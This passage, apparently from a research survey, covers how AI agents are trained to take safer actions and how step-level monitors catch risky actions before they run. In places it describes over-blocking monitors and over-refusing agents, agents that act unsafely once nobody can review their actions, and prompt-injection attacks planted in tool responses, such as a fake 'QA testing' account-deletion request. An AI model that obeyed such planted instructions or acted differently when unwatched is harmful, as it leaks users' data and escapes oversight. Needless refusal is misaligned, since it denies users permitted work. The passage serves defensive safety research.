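A language model then judges each pair and keeps it only if information already in the context justifies the safer action, the agent can carry out that action without giving up the task, and the action removes the hazard. The judge accepted 675 of 743 pairs, and the researchers removed another 42 by hand. In 67 of the 743 pairs, the agent had ignored the hint and repeated its unsafe action. The judge rejected 60 of these, and the researchers removed the other seven. Of the final 633 pairs, 475 came from the 78 training tasks.

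Training starts with a short round of imitation, in which the agent learns to produce the safer actions. A frozen copy of this agent becomes the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The agent then trains with the DPO loss. The prompt is the context $h_k$ at the repaired step, the chosen answer is the safer action $y_k^+$, and the rejected answer is the original action $y_k^-$. Training increases the difference

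$$r(h_k, y_k^+) - r(h_k, y_k^-), \qquad r(h,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)}.$$

In the fan example, this makes "turn off the fan" more likely relative to "wipe the fan" when the towel is wet and the fan is running.

### Why pairs of whole runs blur the signal

DPO can also compare a safe run with an unsafe one. The difference inside the loss is then a sum over all the steps of both runs:

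$$\sum_t r(h_t^+, y_t^+) \;-\; \sum_t r(h_t^-, y_t^-)$$

The loss depends only on this total, so training can lower the loss by making any action in the safe run more likely or any action in the unsafe run less likely. Suppose the agent soaked the towel before moving a chair in the safe run, but moved the chair first in the unsafe run. The loss rewards soaking the towel first, just as it rewards turning off the fan. It also discourages useful actions in the unsafe run, such as soaking the towel.

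If both runs begin with exactly the same outputs, the terms for those outputs cancel. But each output includes a sentence of reasoning, which two runs will rarely word identically. Once the agent has acted differently in the two runs, the later terms also compare actions taken in different situations.

With enough pairs, accidental differences should average out. In some pairs the agent moves the chair first in the safe run, and in others it does so in the unsafe run, but turning off the fan is always part of the safe run. SafeBranch trained its agent on only 475 branch pairs, about six per training task, and Lee and colleagues gave the whole-run version a similar amount of data. More data would not average out differences that are correlated with safety. For example, if many safe runs are safe because the agent never got far, the agent learns to make less progress.

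In the peach task described earlier, an agent trained on whole-run pairs put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. An agent trained only by imitation wiped the plate, but then placed the peach repeatedly and never declared the task done. The agent trained on branch pairs completed the task safely.

### Results on household tasks

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, and tested it on 32 *IS-Bench* tasks not used in training. They also built two sets of modified tasks, 147 with an unrelated object added to the scene and 138 with an unfamiliar object in place of the one the agent has to handle. The table gives the share of tasks completed safely, with the share completed, safely or not, in brackets.

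| Training | 32 original tasks | Added object | Replaced object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% (65.6%) | 5.1% (89.9%) | 4.8% (80.3%) |
| Imitation | 21.9% (59.4%) | 34.7% (71.4%) | 43.4% (75.5%) |
| Whole-run pairs | 0.0% (65.6%) | 11.8% (61.3%) | 7.5% (74.8%) |
| Whole-run pairs, both runs successful | 0.0% (59.4%) | 9.7% (79.6%) | 6.3% (77.4%) |
| Branch pairs | 28.1% (59.4%) | 35.5% (81.9%) | 46.9% (69.4%) |

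On the original tasks, the agent safely completes 1 task without training, 7 after imitation, none after training on whole-run pairs and 9 after training on branch pairs. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase from 1 to 9, but it could easily explain the two-task lead over imitation. On the tasks with an added object, branch pairs lead imitation by about one task in 147.

Imitation does well here partly because its training examples include the safer actions that SafeBranch obtained by rolling runs back, though not the unsafe actions they replaced. Most of the gain in safe completions therefore seems to come from training on a good action at the right step, and less from contrasting it with the bad one. The contrast may matter more for individual hazards. With an added object, the agent satisfied 58.9% of the safety conditions after training on branch pairs and 39.0% after imitation.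 These percentages are less certain than the others because the paper's breakdown by hazard type gives a lower figure for the two modified sets together (53.5%) than the main results give for either one.

Training on the same pairs with a different preference loss also made the agent safer than the untrained agent on all three sets, so the benefit does not depend on the exact loss.

Branch-pair training made the agent somewhat worse at finishing tasks. It completed 19 of the 32 original tasks, compared with 21 before training, and the drop was larger on the modified sets (8 and 11 percentage points). This might be a side effect of the imitation round. An agent trained on branch pairs without that round completed 21 tasks, 8 of them safely.

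The fully trained agent failed to complete 23 tasks safely. It did not finish 13 of them, and it finished the other 10 unsafely. In 9 of those 10 it left a hazard at the end, so omissions such as not closing the tap were still its main safety fault.

Keeping the critic during deployment worked better. With GPT-4o reviewing its steps, the untrained agent safely completed 40.6% of the original tasks, 52.4% of those with an added object and 61.6% of those with a replaced one. The advantage of training is that the extra computation is done only once. Building and filtering the pairs took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, as many as a critic that reviews every step would make in about 235 runs. SafeBranch also needed 67 hours of GPU time.

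### Repairs without a rollback

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to SafetyALFRED, a benchmark built on a different household simulator. They used recorded runs, so the agent never acted in the simulator and there was nothing to roll back. At each recorded hazard, the agent chose an action once without a hint and once with the hazard category as a hint. If the hinted choice matched the safe action in the recording, the two choices became a pair. After filtering, 367 pairs remained.

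Training on them raised the share of hazards that the agent handled correctly from 27.4% to 43.8%:

| Hazard | Training pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 123 | 3.4% | 42.8% |
| Misuse of appliances | 100 | 4.8% | 20.2% |
| Unsanitary handling | 144 | 63.0% | 71.1% |
| Spoiled food | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Falls and trips | 0 | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The two hazard types without pairs hardly improved. A hint can only bring out a safe action the agent can already produce, and a category name was not enough for these hazards. A more detailed hint might have worked, or a stronger model could have supplied the action.

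The test also measures less than the one in *IS-Bench*. An action counts as correct only if it matches the recorded one, so a different safe action would score zero. The agent's choice also does not affect later steps. The results show that similar pairs can teach an agent to choose safer actions in a second setting, but not that it would complete more of those tasks safely.

### Small tests and a favourable checkpoint

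Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training and choose one at the end. Lee and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its safe completions on the same 32 tasks they used to report the results. This probably makes all the trained agents look better than they are, and the effect could be large for SafeBranch. Its safe completion rate fell from 28.1% at step 30 of training to 16.1% at step 50 and 3.4% at step 150. At step 50, it would have scored below the best imitation checkpoint.

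They also ran each training method with only one random seed. Another run could give a different ranking, especially between imitation and branch pairs.

The modified sets are a useful check because they were not used to choose the checkpoint. However, they may closely resemble tasks the agent trained on. The set with an added object has at most two versions of each original task, so the 32 test tasks could account for at most 64 of its 147 tasks. Many of the rest are probably versions of training tasks, with the same goals and safety conditions. This might explain why the agent did better on the modified sets than on the original test tasks.

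SafeBranch also depends on features of a simulator, because a program has to recognise the violation and the system has to restore the scene exactly. Lee and colleagues suggest that on a real robot, a person or a monitor could stop an unsafe action before it happens and pair it with a correction. A person could also reset the scene after a recoverable mistake. For irreversible hazards, they recommend collecting the examples in simulation or stopping the action before it executes.

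Some software runs would be easier to roll back. In the email example, the assistant had only listed files and read a web page before it wrote its bad plan, so restoring its context to that point requires no change to the outside world. The email couldn't be undone once sent, but a check could stop it before then.

### Whether the critic chose the right step

Lee and colleagues did not compare the critic's choice of step with human labels or test the other steps in the same run. They reviewed 100 pairs by hand, and the judge model's verdicts matched theirs on 93%. The review and the judge used the same three criteria: whether the context justifies the safer action, whether the agent can carry it out, and whether it removes the hazard. None of these covers whether another step would have been a better place for the repair.

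The third criterion gives some evidence of where the safety-critical step is, because an action can remove the hazard only at a step where the hazard was still avoidable. But several steps can meet this criterion. For example, the agent could have turned off the tap at any of three points after soaking the towel, and a pair at each point would pass.

The only direct figure is that 255 of 390 repairs avoided the hazard in pairs where the reason for the danger lies earlier in the run. The critic did not necessarily choose the wrong step in all of the other 135, since the hint may have been poor or the agent may have ignored it. Even in the successful repairs, the critic may have chosen a step later than the one that made the violation likely.

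The critic's job was also easier than finding a step in an ordinary log. For 268 of the 853 violations, the program had already identified the unsafe action. For a missing final action, the critic only had to recognise the type of fault. Its success here is weak evidence of how well it would find the bad plan in a long email run.

### Keeping only repairs that rescue the run

One way to make up for uncertain localisation is to test each repair by letting the agent finish the run. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, do this for an agent with 8 billion parameters that answers research questions by searching the web and reading files. Their method is about task success, not safety. It starts from a failed run and has four stages:

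1. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposes five alternative actions at each step.
2. The same model scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65.
3. The system carries out the high-scoring alternative, and the agent completes the rest of the run by itself.
4. If the final answer is correct, the alternative and the original action become a training pair.

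On 103 questions from the benchmark GAIA, training on these pairs raised the agent's accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%. Training on whole-run pairs and training on pairs at every step both raised it to 38.9%. On 100 questions from a second benchmark, training on these pairs raised accuracy from 23% to 29%, compared with 22% for whole-run pairs and 25% for pairs at every step. Each figure is an average of three runs.

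The test in stages 3 and 4 seems to account for much of the gain. Without it, the method produced 4,126 pairs and reached 43.6% on GAIA. The test cut these to 671 pairs, and the agent scored higher. So most of the repairs that a strong model rated as good did not lead this agent to a correct answer. Dropping the scores in stage 2 and testing every alternative gave 48.5%, nearly the same accuracy as the full method, but produced about three times as many pairs.

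As with AgenTracer's corrections, a repair can pass the test by luck. If the agent would succeed in 30% of attempts whatever it did next, at least one of five alternatives would pass 83% of the time. Fresh runs with the original action would show whether the alternative made a difference.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also tried taking the better action from the agent's own attempts, which gave 42.7%, compared with 49.5% when Claude supplied the action. In SafeBranch, the agent produces its own alternative, but only after reading a hint from a stronger model. Both methods therefore rely on outside help, and neither shows that an agent could repair its runs alone.

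A safety version of this test would have to check both that the run was safe and that the agent finished the task.

### Giving selected steps their own reward

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use replayed steps to calculate rewards during reinforcement learning. Their agent fixes bugs in software, and tests decide whether a run succeeds ($R = 1$) or fails ($R = 0$). The method picks up to four steps in a run, returns to each one, and has the agent take a different action and continue to the end. The step then gets the advantage

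$$\hat A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the original run and $\tilde\tau_t$ is the new run from step $t$. If the original run failed and the new one passed, the original action gets −1. If both had the same result, the action gets 0. The remaining steps get the usual GRPO advantage for the whole run.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 36.4% for ordinary GRPO. Replaying steps takes extra time, so Li, Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO for the same amount of time on the same hardware. It reached 36.7%, so the gain did not come just from more computation.

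In a shorter experiment, they used the replayed runs differently, replacing the original run whenever a new one did better. This scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for the step-level rewards and 33.3% for plain GRPO. The agent therefore learned more from the difference between the two outcomes than from an extra successful run.

The advantage depends on replay using little of the budget. When Li, Wang and colleagues doubled the share of a fixed budget that each replay used, their method scored 34.8%, still ahead of GRPO at 33.4% in that test. When each replay used four times the original share, the method scored 33.2%. In a physics simulator that has to render new images after each action, replay might well use too much of the budget for the method to keep its advantage.

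For safety, a bigger problem is that the method picks steps where the agent is uncertain and skips those where it is nearly sure. If an agent almost always wipes the fan while it is running, the method will probably never test another action at that step. The hint in SafeBranch is designed for this kind of habitual mistake. A safety version of the method could use a critic to suggest the alternative action and keep the replayed outcome as the reward.

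### Safety gains from whole-run comparisons

Whole-run pairs failed in *IS-Bench*, but *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports safety gains from whole-run comparisons, using a method called MOSAIC. Its agents use software tools and can write out a safety check before any action. They can also end the run by refusing.

During training, the agent makes four attempts at each task. GPT-4o compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, up to 3 points. The method adds points for correct formatting and subtracts some for long outputs. It then trains the agent on the total score with GRPO, without labels for individual steps.

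Agarwal and colleagues tested three open models on benchmarks they had not used for training. In the table, harm is the average score on harmful requests, and lower is better. Attacks are instructions planted in the user's message (direct) or in a tool's response (indirect).

| Model | Harm | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
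| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |

Qwen2.5 became clearly safer. Qwen3 mainly became better at finishing harmless tasks, but it also resisted direct attacks more often. Phi-4 became less safe on all three measures but refused fewer harmless requests. This may be because the judge's instructions favour completing the task over refusing when the case is unclear.

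For Qwen2.5, comparing attempts worked better than rating each one separately. Harm was 0.09 with comparisons and 0.14 with ratings, and direct attacks succeeded 42% of the time with comparisons and 51% with ratings. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a single rating doesn't capture when an agent went wrong, because an agent that refuses immediately and one that follows a planted instruction before stopping can end up in similar states. A judge that sees both runs can prefer the early refusal.

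The explicit safety check had mixed effects. Without it, Qwen2.5 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 87%, and direct attacks succeeded more often, but indirect attacks succeeded 24% of the time instead of 33%.

### What could explain the difference

No experiment compares the two approaches on the same tasks. Agarwal and colleagues didn't train on branch pairs, and Lee and colleagues didn't use whole-run comparisons in reinforcement learning. Training an agent in *IS-Bench* with MOSAIC's kind of reward and the same amount of simulator time as SafeBranch would help settle the question. For now, several explanations are plausible.

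The position of the critical choice in the run probably matters. With a harmful request, the right choice is to refuse immediately, as the judge's instructions specify. All four attempts start from the same request, so an attempt that refuses at the first step and one that doesn't form something close to a branch pair. In the fan run, the agent must do several useful things before the dangerous choice comes up and still has to finish the task afterwards, so refusing would not count as a success.

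The results for planted instructions fit this explanation. A direct attack is already in the context at the first step, while an indirect one arrives later in a tool's response. Both Qwen models improved more against direct attacks than indirect ones. This is weak evidence, because Phi-4 got worse against both kinds, and indirect attacks may simply be harder to resist.

The amount and freshness of the data also differ. The whole-run pairs in *IS-Bench* were a fixed set of a few hundred. In MOSAIC, the agent keeps producing new attempts as it learns, and every group of four gives six comparisons, so accidental differences have more chance to average out. Coding experiments by Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that training on whole-run feedback can work this way, though less efficiently than with step-level rewards. A model trained with ordinary GRPO on 24,000 runs, using only whole-run rewards,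 solved 36.4% of the problems, compared with about 23% for the same model without training. Adding step-level rewards raised the result by another five percentage points.

Finally, the agents started from very different levels of safety. The untrained agent in *IS-Bench* completed only one of the 32 test tasks safely, so its runs probably contained few good examples to prefer. The three models in MOSAIC refused 74–94% of harmful requests before training. Comparing whole runs can reinforce safe behaviour only if the agent sometimes shows it. When it almost never does, someone has to supply the missing action, for example by rolling back the run and giving a hint.

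## Recognising the critical step before it is executed

Retraining makes unsafe choices rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so a monitor may still have to check each action before the agent executes it. The monitor receives the task, the run so far and the proposed action, then allows the action, asks for clarification or stops it.

Recognising a critical step before it is executed is harder than finding the responsible step afterwards, because the monitor can't see what happens next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same difficulty with the shortened runs in *HINTBench*.

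### Stopping now or waiting

Stopping the agent early loses useful work, but waiting too long fails to prevent the harm. The best time to stop depends on how reliably the monitor would catch the violation later.

In the email run, the violation probability is 0.30 once the altered page has loaded at step 2. Suppose the monitor catches four out of five attempts to send the customer file and never blocks a legitimate email. If it waits for the attempt, the data leaks in 0.30 × 0.2 = 6% of the runs that reach this point. If it stops them all at step 2, nothing leaks, but 70% of them would have ended safely. Stopping is worthwhile only if a leak is more than about 12 times as bad as a lost run (0.70 / 0.06). After the bad plan at step 3, this threshold falls to about 0.9 (0.15 / 0.17), so the monitor should stop the run unless a leak is less bad than a lost sales report.

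A monitor that never missed a violation could always wait until the last step at which it could still prevent one. The less reliable a monitor is, the earlier it should act. Asking a question disrupts the task less than stopping it, but someone who knows the answer has to be available.

### Rewards that depend on the stage

Gu and colleagues train their monitor, StepSafe, with rewards that change in stages as the run approaches the harm. The stages are based on the signal, boundary and last preventable step described earlier. The last column of the table shows how their labelling instructions apply to the email run, where the plan is the signal and attaching the file is the boundary.

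| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop | Email run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or any step of a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| From the signal until just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 | Step 3 |
| Boundary, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 | Step 4 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 | None |
| Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 | Step 5 |

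The training data contain 3,184 recorded runs with 22,000 labelled steps. The monitor goes through each run eight times. If it answers "continue", it moves on to the next recorded action, and if it asks or stops, that pass ends. The recorded actions never change, so several passes usually produce answers for exactly the same context. Training compares each answer only with the others given there. If $n$ passes reach a context and answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

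$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

Suppose six of the eight answers at step 4 are "continue" and two are "stop". Each "stop" gets an advantage of 1 + 5/7 ≈ 1.71, and each "continue" gets −1 + 3/7 ≈ −0.57. Answers at later steps don't affect these values, although they would if the whole run got a single reward.

StepSafe needs to weight routine and intervention steps equally because about 85% of the labelled steps call for "continue". Imbalance is also a serious problem in simpler training. A monitor trained to imitate the correct answer at every step missed 67.1% of violations, while one trained on a more balanced selection missed 38.7%.

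As with GRPO, the comparison provides no training signal when all the rewards are equal. Gu and colleagues sampled eight answers at each of 4,111 contexts before reinforcement learning. The decisions were all correct at 54.8% of the contexts and all wrong at 5.0%. To learn from the second group, StepSafe uses an extra training signal. A copy of the monitor receives the correct label and an explanation, and training favours the words to which this copy assigns a higher probability. For safe steps, the copy also receives rules that the monitor wrote about its own false alarms. StepSafe keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it is tested on and none of the known violations.

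The extra signal hardly helped in cases where every answer had been wrong. After training with it, 16.9% of the answers in those cases were correct, compared with 15.1% after training without it. It was more useful for telling similar runs apart. On 327 pairs of a safe and an unsafe run of the same task, the share of pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 68.2% to 75.5%.

### Testing the credit rules

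Gu and colleagues compared four rules for assigning credit by training the same 4-billion-parameter model with each, leaving out the initial imitation round. A violation counts as missed if the monitor doesn't intervene by the last preventable step. *Youden's J* is the share of unsafe runs flagged plus the share of safe runs not flagged, minus 100%. A monitor that flags runs at random scores 0.

| Credit rule | Violations missed | Safe runs left alone | Youden's J |
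|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
| A reward per step, compared with all steps of the task | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| Comparison in the same context, with credit for later decisions | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| StepSafe's comparison in the same context | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Rewarding each step separately did not help by itself. A correct "continue" at step 1 and a correct "stop" at step 5 answer different questions, so we learn little about either decision by comparing their rewards.

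StepSafe's rule missed the fewest violations but also raised the most false alarms, so part of its advantage comes from intervening more often. Its lead in Youden's J is only 1.6 points. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the full system's J had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If these simpler versions vary as much, this lead could be chance. StepSafe's rule also weights routine and intervention steps equally, which the other three do not, so the test can't show how much of the effect comes from the comparison.

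The stage-dependent rewards mainly affect timing. Replacing them with a simple reward for correctly deciding whether to intervene barely changed J (41.0), but it reduced the share of unsafe runs in which the first "stop" came exactly at the boundary from 30.7% to 26.5%.

### How often the monitor intervenes in time

The fully trained monitor comes in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table compares them with other monitors and with general models given StepSafe's instructions.

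| Monitor | Violations missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

AgentDoG misses few violations because it flags most runs, safe or not. The larger StepSafe model misses about as many violations as Claude Sonnet 5 but raises false alarms on more than twice as many safe runs. A small model that can run beside every agent may still be worth using despite the extra false alarms, depending on how disruptive an interruption is.

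Gu and colleagues measured the timing of interventions on 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent acted at least once before the last preventable step. The 8-billion-parameter model first intervened before that step in 59.8% of the runs and at that step in 29.3%. In the other 10.9%, it did not intervene in time.

An earlier intervention can be correct, because the rewards favour asking as soon as the signal appears. But the timing test measures only the distance from the last preventable step, so an alarm raised before any sign of danger also counts as preventing the harm. The same model flagged 25.2% of safe runs, so some of its early interventions in unsafe runs were probably false alarms too.

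The test also counts a question as an intervention if the monitor rates the risk at 50 or more out of 100. The runs are recordings, so nobody answers the question, but a real user might answer "yes, go ahead". Similarly, leaving a safe run alone means only that the monitor raised no alarm, since no agent had to finish the task.

### Whether the landmarks are in the right place

Both the training and the timing results depend on the landmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna placed them after reading the complete run and its published verdict. A second model then checked each label against the part of the run visible at that step, without seeing the verdict or the first model's reasoning. Programs checked the format and the quoted evidence. No human annotators placed or checked the landmarks.

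Gu and colleagues argue that the landmarks agree with the published verdicts. If the last preventable step were marked too early, timely interventions would count as late, and monitors would seem to catch far fewer violations in time than they caught overall. For 12 of 14 monitors, the share of violations caught in time and the share caught overall differ by at most 2.3 percentage points.

This is reasonable evidence that the labels aren't usually too early, but it can't rule out that they are too late. If GPT-5.6 Luna had marked the final action of every run, the two shares would be identical. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.982 between Youden's J and a version that counts only timely interventions. Both scores include the share of safe runs left alone, so they would correlate strongly even if many landmarks were misplaced.

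StepSafe has a further advantage in the timing test because its training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. It may have learned where GPT-5.6 Luna tends to place the last preventable step, while the other monitors were not trained on those labels. Having people independently mark a sample of runs would help. Researchers could test the last preventable step more directly by replaying runs, stopping the agent either at the marked action or one step later, and checking whether the harm still occurs.

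### Placing the risk at a known step

Zheng and colleagues largely avoid this labelling problem by choosing the unsafe step before they generate the run. Their system picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm and a set of tools. A language model writes a scenario and a plan with one unsafe action, and a simulator runs the plan. The system then keeps everything before that action and generates two safe endings. In one the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and completes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless task.

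In the email example, the assistant might decline to send the customer file in the first safe ending and send only the sales report in the second. In the harmless run, it might email a customer file to a colleague who is allowed to have it. Without this run, a monitor could learn that attaching files is dangerous in itself.

The harmless runs raised the F1 score on one test of single actions from 69.2 to 75.2. Training on partial runs as well as complete ones raised average accuracy on complete runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. A version trained on two sources of risk was 74.9% accurate on six it had not been trained on, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight.

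After imitation training, StepGuard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore give more weight during reinforcement learning to whichever class has the lower accuracy. This produced an accuracy of 86.4% on unsafe cases and 78.4% on safe ones, compared with 88.3% and 75.3% with ordinary GRPO.

StepGuard was also tested with an agent as it carried out tasks. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks with planted instructions, it reduced the average share of successful attacks by 77.3%, from about 23% to 5%, while task performance fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be harmful, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. StepGuard therefore seems much better at stopping hijacked agents than at telling harmful requests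 from harmless ones.

### Forecasting later harm

StepSafe and StepGuard give a verdict directly from the run so far and the proposed action. Vanguard, the monitor that Xiong and colleagues trained, first writes a short forecast of what will happen next and then bases its verdict on both the run and the forecast. In the graphics driver example, a useful forecast would be that the new driver will break the earlier workflow.

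During training, the monitor writes several forecasts for each partial run and gives several verdicts for each forecast. A forecast earns the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim} + \lambda u,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how well the forecast agrees with a summary of what really happened, and $u$ is the average reward of the verdicts based on it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a forecast has to be accurate and also help the monitor reach the right verdict.

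Forecasting seems to help. Averaged over three benchmarks, 7.2% of attacks or risky tasks ended unsafely with the full method, compared with 12.3% when the trained monitor skipped the forecast and 14.9% when its training had included no forecasting. The rate was 5.2% when the monitor received a summary of what actually happened next, so perfect forecasts would have prevented only about a quarter of the remaining failures. In the rest, the monitor presumably misjudged a danger that the summary described.

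The next table shows the share of unsafe outcomes when Vanguard could see only the first part of each run.

| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| First 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| First 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| First 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

On AgentDojo, Vanguard achieved most of its benefit with half the run visible. It needed much more of the run on AgentLAB, where attacks are spread over many turns, and on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans. Changing the reward cannot fully make up for evidence that has not yet appeared in the run.

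AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which Xiong and colleagues report how many harmless tasks the agent completed. It completed 68.0% both with Vanguard and without a monitor. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.75, average unsafe outcomes fell to 3.4%, but completed harmless tasks on AgentDojo fell to 46.4%. Without this measure, a monitor that blocks too much can look excellent on the other benchmarks, and the drop on *LPS-Bench* from 84.2% to 7.5% may partly reflect excessive blocking.

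### Runs cut just before the decision

Shang and colleagues test the agent's own judgement at the critical moment, without a separate monitor. They took 157 recorded runs in which the danger arose from ordinary use rather than an attack. They stopped each run at the point where the risky information first appears, and for 54 of the runs they also made a version that stops just before the agent acts on that information. Language models then produced variations, each changing one feature of the situation, such as how many people the action affects or whether anyone can review it first. The final set has 1,249 items.

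General open-weight models acted unsafely on 12–22% of items with a safe path and 58–83% of items without one, an even wider gap than the one described earlier for frontier models. When there was no safe path, frontier models most often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models more often carried out the request.

Removing oversight had the largest effect among the controlled changes. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe when nobody could review the action before it took effect. Increasing the number of people or objects affected made 14 of 78 cases (17.9%) unsafe.

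Oversight matters because it changes which step is the last at which harm can be prevented. If a confirmation screen follows the agent's proposal, someone can still cancel the action, but without the screen, the proposal is the last step at which it can be stopped. The same model behaviour may therefore be safe only when the screen is there. A monitor needs information about which checks will follow, or it may leave a harmful action to a check that doesn't exist.

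Recognising a risk also didn't guarantee a safe action. Even when Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning described the harmful consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. A monitor should therefore evaluate the proposed action, even if the agent's reasoning sounds careful.

The verdicts are somewhat uncertain. A panel of five language models matched the human safety label on 66 of the 84 actions checked (78.6%), but the main results use a panel of three. This level of agreement is high enough to support the large differences between conditions, but not small differences between models.

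### When the text does not show what is allowed

In one of these variations, the user gives advance approval to share customers' personal data and then becomes unavailable. Models that had previously checked first now shared the data. Whether this was unsafe depends on whether the user had the right to approve it, which may not be clear from the conversation.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that no amount of training on the text a model receives can teach it to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, because that text does not include the authority the user granted. A model can learn to recognise insulting text from examples because such text is harmful whoever asked for it, but a command to delete an account is harmful only if it goes beyond what the user authorised. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority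 granted, the action oversteps when $\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$.

The argument holds whenever the permission is missing from the text the monitor receives. Suppose two companies use the same assistant, and only one lets it send customer data to suppliers. If the monitor receives identical text in both cases, it has to give the same verdict and will be wrong for one of them.

Their evidence is mostly about agents trained to refuse. In one example, an attacker plants a request for the agent to demonstrate account deletion "as part of QA testing". The original model refused, but a version trained to resist attacks complied with 78% of attacks of this kind, apparently because these attacks lacked the wording it had learned to reject. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. These results are strong reasons to doubt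 that kind of training, but they don't show that a separate monitor fails.

Li and Zhao recommend an outside check at the point where the agent calls a tool. The check holds a record of the permissions the user has granted, and it allows the action, narrows its scope or refers it to a person. They want it to be mechanical so that misleading wording can't affect its result. StepSafe's input already includes an access policy, and some of its training pairs share all their earlier steps and differ only in a permission or a recipient. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a language model should do the checking.

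### Monitors with a written policy

An explicit policy gives the monitor much of the missing information. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on policies about tools, resources and the conditions for using them. They used 698 scenarios to generate training data and 254 others for human-reviewed tests. Every violation uses a tool that the policy permits, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them, and the monitor has to check what the agent does with the tool.

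The monitor reduced the share of successful attacks by 40–44% compared with only putting the policy in the agent's instructions, and it rejected fewer legitimate actions. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that training can't help at all. But more than half of the violations that got past the agent's instructions still happened with the monitor in place.

Detecting policy violations also seems to be a separate skill from spotting general danger, since an agent can break a company rule without doing anything that looks harmful out of context. *PolicyGuardBench*, the benchmark in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), tests whether a monitor can tell if a web agent's run breaks a given policy. The paper reports that existing safety monitors transfer poorly to this task.

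A large organisation may have too many policies to give a monitor all of them at once. The monitor in *RePolicy* (2026) first reads short descriptions of what each policy covers, then retrieves the full text of those that seem to apply and judges the run against them. This saves space, but the monitor can now also fail by retrieving the wrong policy, even if it applies that policy correctly. It judges complete runs, so its design would need testing on partial runs before it could block actions.

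A written policy still has to cover the specific case, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that nobody has a general way to specify authority for open-ended tasks. Mechanical checks work best for limits that a program can read directly, such as which folder an agent may open. In the email run, a check that tested only whether the assistant may email this supplier would let the leak through, because the tool and the recipient are both allowed. To stop the leak, the check would have to detect customer data in the attachment.
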